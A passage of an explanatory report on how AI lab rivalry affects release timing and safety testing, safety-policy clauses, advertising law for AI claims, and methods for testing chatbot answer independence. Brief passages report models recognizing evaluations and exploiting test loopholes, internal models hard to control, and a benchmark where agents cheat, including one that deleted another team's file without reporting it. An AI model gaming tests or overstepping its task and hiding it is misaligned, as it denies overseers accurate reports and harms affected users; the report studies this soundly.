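OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to speak to Newsom shortly before the vote, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo found it unclear whether Altman had any part in them, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

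The law has gaps where the research on companion apps suggests it is most needed. Existing products don't need independent audits until 2029 at the earliest, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including those that De Freitas and colleagues found to be the most manipulative. The rule against discouraging breaks should cover "I exist solely for you," but a company could argue that "I want to say one more thing" doesn't discourage anyone from leaving. A company that checks ages can still use either line with adults.

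## Does rivalry make labs release sooner and test less?

Labs still mostly decide for themselves when to release a model and how long to test it first. Competition has clearly affected some release dates. The evidence that competition has also shortened safety testing is weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed employees whose accounts OpenAI disputes.

Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public. Sundar Pichai explained in 2025 that it "still had a lot of issues" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). After ChatGPT's success, Google declared a "code red" and released its own chatbot, then called Bard, in March 2023. Google's AI products later produced historically inaccurate images and advised people to eat glue and rocks. But Pichai also said that "in a different world" Google would probably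 have launched a few months later, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT sped up the release.

### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, the positions had reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks afterward Altman declared his own code red. In a memo sent on December 1, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Many accounts give the date as December 2, when news of the memo spread.

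The memo's first effect was to delay products. PPC Land reported that Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI announced its test of ads 46 days later. Competition with Google therefore gave users a few more weeks without ads in ChatGPT, while OpenAI's staff worked on the quality of the main product.

The code red also made speed a priority. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said a week later that the company was starting to "push on the rate at which we see improvement" in certain areas, according to Fortune (2025). On December 11, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1. It had planned the release for later in December but moved it up because of Gemini 3, according to a report by The Verge summarized in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025).

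OpenAI rejected that account. Its executives told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini 3, since the company had worked on it for "many months" (Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025)). Fidji Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week," and OpenAI said some business customers had been testing the model for several weeks (Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025)).

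Both accounts can be largely true, since a model can take months to build and still come out a week or two early. Altman had already promised a new model for the following week in the memo, so the code red probably didn't set the date. But he also told staff that this model beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, which makes it hard to believe that Google didn't affect the timing. In any case, the change was small, at most 20 days if OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 by the end of December.

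There is no good evidence that OpenAI cut safety tests to gain those days. aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a reposted news article, says some employees reportedly asked for a later release, but they wanted more time to improve the model. Simo said GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models on nearly every measure of safety, including its handling of self-harm and emotional reliance. She also said OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident staff have followed the safety procedures.

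### Shorter tests and late reports

The strongest evidence that rivalry shortened testing comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. "We basically failed at the process," an unnamed employee told the paper. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

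The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. If that is right, the date of Google's conference helped determine how much time the safety team had. The rush probably gained OpenAI little more than a day of better publicity, since GPT-4o would have been the same model a month later.

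In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing times had kept shrinking. Outside and internal testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a later model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI revised its safety rules shortly after these reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

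OpenAI's reply has some merit, because a computer can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. But automated tests mostly look for problems that someone has already thought of. The tester's account suggests that people found some of GPT-4's worst abilities by exploring the model for a long time, and automation doesn't obviously replace that.

Testing has also become harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often recognize that they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A week of testing may therefore reveal less than it did in 2023, even with better tools.

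Several important system cards, which some labs call model cards, also came late in 2024 and 2025, and one never came.

| Model | Release | Safety report | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | A full report would follow the launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | The March release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
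| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Because the reports came late, people used the models for weeks or months without being able to check the developers' evidence, and many reviewers had moved on to newer models by the time the reports appeared. The delays don't prove that the labs skipped their tests. Competition is a plausible reason for them, since a lab in a hurry will finish the product before the report, but none of the companies gave that explanation. California's reporting law has since made such delays riskier for the largest developers.

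### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some labs take competitors into account in their safety rules. OpenAI's rules normally forbid it to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice (*Preparedness Framework*).

The exception appears in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, where OpenAI writes that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI promises to do so only after confirming that the risks in the world have changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.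 Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared. The clause still seems to be in force, since OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. This is reasonable up to a point, but some people ChatGPT refuses will give up rather than look for another model, and others may not know which model would help them. OpenAI would also be the one deciding whether the clause applies, at a time when relaxing its rules would be profitable. The public announcement is the most useful of the four conditions because it would at least let others object.

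Anthropic's 2023 pledge included a promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Since dropping that promise in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)). It has instead made "competitor-contingent commitments," which apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

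Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly in places from its promises about its own conduct. One example concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons whose effects would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that the industry use protections that even a well-funded team of attackers would be unlikely to defeat. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as those it already uses against less capable attackers and will cover more kinds of request, and that it will give governments policy advice.

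Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses alone while others carry on, "has not yet arisen." So Anthropic gave up its promise because of competition it expected, before the promise had required it to pause. That could be sensible planning, since a company that changes its rules at the last moment looks even worse. But it means nobody knows how a pause by Anthropic would have affected the other labs.

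Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in its 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of some measures might depend on other developers adopting them too. Under all three policies, the least careful frontier lab can influence how careful the others are. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, and Anthropic's strictest commitments never take effect if one competitor declines to match them.

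### When labs have waited

Labs have also delayed releases despite competition. Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and took most of the consumer market. Nobody can know whether Claude would have become as popular if Anthropic had released it first, but labs learned from the episode that they might lose users by waiting.

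In July 2025, Altman postponed a model that people could download and run themselves, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released it on August 5. Caution made particular sense because OpenAI couldn't recall the model once people had copied it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026 is another example of caution, though critics called it marketing.

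These cases show that competition does not force every lab to release every model as soon as it works. But most of the delays were short. OpenAI's lasted a few weeks, and a modified version of Mythos reached the public after two months. Labs seem willing to delay a release when they can point to a specific danger, but they rarely cancel a product.

### Calls for a shared slowdown

If each lab is afraid to slow down alone, a rule that slows them all might suit everyone. Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated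 AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis backed him.

Amodei gave details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). That charge is partly fair for the testing rules, which would be hardest on companies with less money. It fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would apply first to the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

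On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. This is a serious practical problem, because a lab that would slow down only if its competitors did needs some way to tell whether they have.

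Executives' calls for limits are evidence that they think competition makes them move faster than they should, since they had an obvious commercial reason not to say so. The calls aren't conclusive, because an executive risks little by supporting a limit that doesn't exist yet, and "our competitors won't stop" is also a convenient excuse for carrying on.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to control in tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

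The report is reassuring about releases, because both labs have evidently held back models that would impress customers. It is less reassuring about development, because a lab can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, and so may stay ahead of its competitors without selling the model.

### When does competition pay for safety?

Competition can also encourage companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how, using a mathematical model of one lab and several companies that build on its technology. In his example, travel agencies use the lab's AI model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses money or reputation, but the lab doesn't, at least directly.

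The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the lab over a fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

At each step, everyone tries to earn as much as possible. Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used, and finds that each agency adds:

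k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

T is the total amount of safety training the agency wants, and n is the number of examples the lab has provided. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the lab's examples because they are less relevant to travel. The agency wants more training when accidents are expensive (b) and when its profits depend heavily on its costs (A). It wants less when examples are expensive (λ). β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

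Suppose that β is 1 and b × A ÷ λ is 10,000, so each agency wants the equivalent of 100 examples. If ρ is 0.5 and the lab provides 3,600 examples, they are worth 60 to the agency, which adds 40 of its own. If the lab provided more, the agencies would add less, until they added none at 10,000. Only beyond that point would more examples from the lab make the chatbots safer.

Competition between agencies raises their spending because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. With five agencies selling very similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β still at 1, each aims for about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximize their combined profits.

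More competitors don't always make products safer, because each additional agency also takes sales from the others, which leaves them with less reason to invest. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of training each one wants by about a fifth.

The lab may spend too little on improvements because it benefits only through the fees. Suppose an improvement cost $1 million and was worth $1.5 million to the agencies together. If bargaining gave the lab half of that value, it would receive $750,000 and lose $250,000. The agencies would be better off paying for the improvement jointly, but each one negotiates alone. The lab won't always underinvest, because with enough customers its half of the value can exceed its costs.

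The most important assumption is that companies pay for their accidents. That is realistic for a travel agency whose chatbot misquotes a refund policy. It is much less realistic for a consumer assistant whose users never detect its bad advice. In that case b is small, and there is little reason to spend on safety. Tsoy also assumes that all the agencies are alike and that AI doesn't drive any of them out of business, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. In an appendix, he considers several competing labs and finds that they would charge lower fees but spend the same amount on safety, as long as switching between them is difficult.

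The model has no release dates, so it can't show whether a lab would launch too soon. It is most useful for showing that competition can help safety when customers notice mistakes and can penalize the seller for them.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) addresses the question of speed more directly. It reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. The table shows what a player earned per round in the game's currency.

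| | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

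Two cautious players each have an incentive to take risks, but both would do worse if they always did. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each would earn 59 units if both always chose Safe. A player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize and could expect about 103 units, after allowing for the risk. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 27.

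The analysis covers 338 people, who chose Unsafe in 58% of rounds after the first. The average was 64% in the group with the lowest risk and about 56% in the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. In one of their simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

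The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker than the effect of copying a rival. The paper doesn't report simple percentages for players who were behind and players who were ahead. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move the same person from a 50% chance to 57%. That result was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those ahead were more likely to choose it again.

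The experiment applies to companies only loosely. The players risked a few pounds over a few minutes and bore any losses themselves, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. Labs have more than one competitor and have to consider regulators, lawsuits and their own employees. They can also talk to each other, which the players couldn't. Both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race, so one player's choice may not fully explain why the other made the same one. Still, the pattern resembles OpenAI's clause, which lets the company weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's weak ones.

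### What are the labs competing for?

AI labs compete for investors and staff as well as consumers. OpenAI's code red was ostensibly about ChatGPT losing ground to Gemini, but Goldman points out that the company was also counting on raising another $100 billion and needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy investors. Investors watch model rankings as well as user numbers. Talented people also prefer to work for a lab that is winning, and dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a company founded by a former OpenAI executive.

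OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 largely to businesses. It released the model to paying users first and emphasized a test of professional tasks, on which GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Kahn noted that Claude had become especially popular with companies for writing software. The release looked like a response to Google's consumer app, but it was therefore also an attempt to win business customers from Anthropic.

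If the Journal's account is right, competition for public attention best explains the launch of GPT-4o, because beating Google by a day mattered only for publicity. Google also changed course after ChatGPT mainly because of consumers, whose searches funded the rest of the company. In both cases, competition for consumers affected the date of a public launch.

The changes to Anthropic's safety policy have little to do with consumers. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and it says it fears that a lab that pauses will lose its ability to do safety research and influence how the technology develops. The strong models that labs keep for internal use bring in no new users. The race to build the most capable model would continue even if every lab stopped advertising and closed its free app, and customers would then be even less able to see how the labs were conducting it.

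## What can hold a lab to what it advertises?

American law requires companies, including AI labs, to have evidence for a factual advertising claim before they make it. So far, regulators have mostly enforced this rule against small companies that sell AI tools. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to address whether a frontier lab's claims about safety, privacy or the independence of its answers are true. For now, anyone who wants to check those claims has to rely largely on what outsiders can test.

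### When is an ad deceptive?

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to Congress. An ad is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains a statement or omission that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC doesn't have to show that an ad misled anyone. It considers the overall impression the ad gives, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. A notice under the text box that answers can be wrong might not excuse a commercial that promised perfect accuracy. The FTC also treats safety claims as material, so a lab would struggle to defend a false one by arguing that customers don't care about safety.

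If reasonable people can understand an ad in two ways and one of them is false, the advertiser is responsible for the false one. A case over Anthropic's Super Bowl spots would probably depend on a survey of how many viewers took the satire as a description of ChatGPT's real ads.

The FTC is slower to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about those loses repeat business. An assistant's safety is close to the opposite case. It is a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge it even after using the product, so the FTC's reasoning supports checking safety claims closely.

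### Praise, facts and evidence

The law mostly allows puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for customers to take seriously. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives "the best pizza in the world" as a likely example. But a company that claims to be the only maker of a certain kind of bottle has made a false statement if someone else makes that kind too.

Anthropic's slogan "AI that you can trust" is probably puffery, but context can turn praise into a factual claim. The FTC once refused to treat the phrase "electronic miracle" as puffery in an ad for a television antenna, because the ad's other exaggerations made buyers more likely to believe it. Anthropic's slogan would carry more legal risk if it appeared above a list of accuracy figures.

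The FTC requires companies to substantiate factual claims, which means already having a reasonable basis for them when the ad appears. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove it. If an ad doesn't specify its evidence, the amount required depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of finding out and what experts consider reasonable. Health and safety claims generally need stronger support, according to Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*. A company that lacked a reasonable basis when the ad appeared has broken the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true, although the FTC often won't pursue such a case.

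OpenAI's report of "no impact on consumer trust metrics" refers to measurements. If the FTC treated that post as advertising, OpenAI would need to have had those measurements when it published the post, but it would not have to make them public.

These rules give labs a reason to be vague. A lab would have to prove a claim that its assistant gives fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000 medical conversations, but it probably wouldn't have to prove that the assistant is "trustworthy". A cautious lawyer would therefore cut the specific claim, even though customers would learn far more from it.

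### Naming a rival

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* (1979) encourages companies to name competitors in their ads, on the grounds that truthful comparisons help people choose and push companies to improve. An ad may make a rival look bad as long as it is truthful and doesn't deceive, and it needs no more evidence than any other ad. Competitors can also sue each other over false or misleading ads under a federal law, the Lanham Act. The court presumes that a literally false ad deceived consumers, but if the ad is only misleading, the company that sues usually has to show what viewers understood.

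European Union law is stricter. Its rules on comparative advertising apply even when an ad identifies a competitor only by implication, so they could cover Anthropic's spots, which never named OpenAI. The comparison must concern features that people can verify and must not denigrate the competitor's brand.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. It can tell a company to withdraw an ad but can't fine it. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. For OpenAI, which had revenue of $13 billion in 2025, the maximum would be $1.3 billion. In the US, the FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive ad, only for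 breaking an order or a specific rule afterward.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading advertising and lets authorities demand proof of factual claims. Two of its provisions are especially relevant to AI companies. One bans search results that don't disclose payment for a higher ranking, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result. The other applies when a company advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. "We show no ads" might qualify as such a commitment, but "we put trust first" would not.

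### Whom have regulators acted against?

Between April 2025 and early 2026, the FTC filed three cases over deceptive marketing of AI products, according to DLA Piper (2026). Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026) describes a longer list that goes back to 2024, and none of the companies on it is a frontier lab. The main settlements of 2025 and 2026 were:

| Company | Claim the FTC challenged | Result |
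|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human one | $193,000 and limits on future claims |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Must hold evidence for accuracy claims |
| Growth Cave | Its AI software would do nearly all the work of setting up an online course | $48.6 million in judgments, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Customers would earn money with its AI business tools | $18 million judgment, of which the operators must pay $50,000 |

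The FTC's case against Workado is the most useful guide for a lab. Independent testing found that Workado's AI detector was right only 53% of the time on general text (Law360, *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The FTC alleged that Workado had trained it almost entirely on academic writing (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). By the same reasoning, a lab that tested its assistant only on short English questions couldn't use the results to advertise safety in month-long conversations or in Hindi.

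Larger companies have had milder treatment. In June 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American ad industry's own watchdog, examined Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive. It found that the study behind the claim measured how productive people felt, not how much they produced, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. Microsoft disagreed but said it would comply. The case closest to a frontier lab came in Italy, where the consumer authority investigated whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case in early 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

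The lack of rulings against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI is weak evidence that their claims are true. The FTC asks companies for their evidence privately and rarely announces such an inquiry before it ends. Its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which it confirmed in September 2026, may or may not cover their advertising.

The FTC may also widen what counts as deception. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy under which a company that secretly steers an AI system away from the answers users reasonably expect could be deceiving them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC relied partly on the companies' own marketing to show what users expect. The proposal was aimed mainly at state law, especially Colorado's, but the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence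 Systems* (2026) refers to steering "for various reasons," and money from advertisers could easily be one.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) describes the FTC's proposal as extending deception law from what companies claim about AI products to how they design them. A lab that secretly trained its assistant to favor sponsors could then be accused of deception even if it had never promised independent answers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that the lab could avoid this by telling users repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously what its system prioritizes. The proposal isn't binding, and the FTC had apparently not adopted it by late summer.

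### Which claims can outsiders check?

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "No ads" | Open the app and look | Paid links that arrive through outside tools |
| "Private" | Read the policy and record what the app sends from a phone | What the lab does with data on its own servers |
| "Ads do not influence answers" | Compare thousands of answers with and without ads | Influence on the model that everyone shares |
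| "Safe" | Test for particular dangers | Rare failures, and dangers nobody thought of |

"Private" is hard to check partly because it covers several promises. OpenAI promises that advertisers can't see people's chats, but it still uses those chats itself to choose ads. "Safe" is even harder to check, because two honest testers could disagree about what it means.

### Does a pledge bind the company?

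Anthropic could put ads in Claude next year without breaking the law, as long as it first stopped advertising Claude as ad-free. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, but a company that did mean to can usually change its mind. Anthropic also allowed for this by promising only to explain any change.

Anthropic would take a legal risk if it used chats from its ad-free years to target ads. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented the data out. Anthropic customers who had paid for a year's subscription might also have a claim if their contract promised no ads.

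OpenAI used stronger language, listing independent answers among the things that "will always remain true." But "always" adds little legal force, since OpenAI could withdraw that promise too. The claim about the present is more useful, because it would be false if advertisers influenced ChatGPT's answers while OpenAI was still telling users they didn't.

A lab that wanted to bind itself to an advertised promise could write it into customer contracts for a fixed period, with refunds if it broke the promise, or sign an agreement with a regulator. OpenAI signed such an agreement, though on a different subject, in October 2025, when California's attorney general let it restructure. One term gave OpenAI a year to add a director who served only on its nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign site, fairly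 calls this the "bare minimum," but a specific requirement with a deadline did at least get OpenAI to do that much.

### What a prospectus adds

Securities law is tougher on false statements than advertising law, but it protects investors rather than consumers. People who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering can sue if the final prospectus contained an important falsehood or left out a fact needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them, and the usual legal protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

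This does little to help users enforce a no-ads pledge. The prospectus had to be accurate when it took effect, so a later change of plan wouldn't make it false. Investors also have to lose money before they can recover any, and ads in Claude might well raise the share price.

Anthropic also told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over that balance, so a user without one can't sue Anthropic for betraying its mission. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is a large enough stake.

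Regulators have used securities law against exaggerated AI claims. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The agency found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, even though people still helped with most orders.

### How to test answer independence

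Suppose researchers want to know whether ChatGPT recommends a certain meal-kit company more often because it buys ads. They could run this experiment:

1. Choose the company and a similar one that doesn't advertise, and publish the questions and scoring rules in advance.
2. Open several hundred free accounts in one country, turn off personalization and memory, and pick half at random to opt out of ads. Both groups then stay on the same plan.
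3. Put the same shopping questions to both groups at the same times, each in a new chat, and stop before the lower message limit of the ad-free accounts.
4. Strip out the ad boxes, then have graders who don't know which group an answer came from record whether it recommends the company.

If the company appears in 20% of answers without ads, the researchers might want to be able to detect a rise to 22%. The number of answers they need in each group is:

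n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The multiplier is again 2.8, for a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detection. The experiment needs about 13,000 answers in total, which is practical because SE Ranking put 50,006 questions to ChatGPT in a day.

Suppose the company that advertises appears in 1,300 of 6,500 answers without ads and 1,430 of 6,500 with them. That is a difference of two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.4, and it would be good evidence that something about the ad-supported accounts favored the company. But if the company that doesn't advertise rose by the same amount, advertising would be a poor explanation.

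The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from one account may resemble each other, even with memory off. If each account supplied 50 answers and the correlation among them were only 0.02, the researchers would need 1.98 times as many answers, or nearly 13,000 per group. They would also have to avoid testing 20 advertisers and reporting only the one positive result, because at the 5% level about one in 20 would test positive by chance.

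Most answers in the group with ads wouldn't carry one, since SE Ranking found ads on about 26% of commercial questions. If payment affected an answer only when an ad appeared beside it, recommendations in those answers would have to rise by almost eight points to lift the whole group by two. Comparing answers that had ads with answers that didn't wouldn't solve this problem, because the topic of a conversation helps determine both the ad and the recommendation.

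### What the test would miss

The experiment's biggest gap is that it can't detect influence that reaches everyone. If OpenAI trained its model to favor advertisers, or put an instruction to do so in the hidden prompt for all users, people without ads would get the same biased answers, and the experiment would show no difference between the two groups.

A before-and-after comparison with companies that never advertised could detect that, but it needs roughly twice as many answers in each period. It is also less conclusive, because companies tend to advertise when they launch a product, and news coverage of the launch could itself change ChatGPT's answers.

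Counting recommendations also misses subtler bias, such as a less favorable description of a competitor or a question that leads toward the advertiser. New accounts with no history may not get the same answers as a customer of three years. Even if the two groups had identical rates, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points either way, so the test could easily miss a one-point rise. Detecting a rise that small would take about 25,600 answers per group.

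OpenAI's terms of use have also barred people from extracting answers automatically, which makes outside testing harder. Researchers who ask for permission reveal which accounts they are using, and a dishonest lab could then treat those accounts differently. Regulators could protect researchers who test in good faith, or order an audit themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes regular independent audits, a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that shape the model's behavior, and a ban on paid influence over answers. An auditor who could read the hidden prompts and the training rewards would find many things that researchers can't learn from 13,000 answers.

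### Could buyers compare safety?

Independent test scores could give careful labs something to advertise that careless ones couldn't honestly copy. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

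| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

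A company's name is a poor guide to these results, since Google made both the third and the last model in the table. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A buyer who wants an agent to manage files should care about cheating, but someone who mostly asks for personal advice would learn more from Gray Swan's test for sycophancy.

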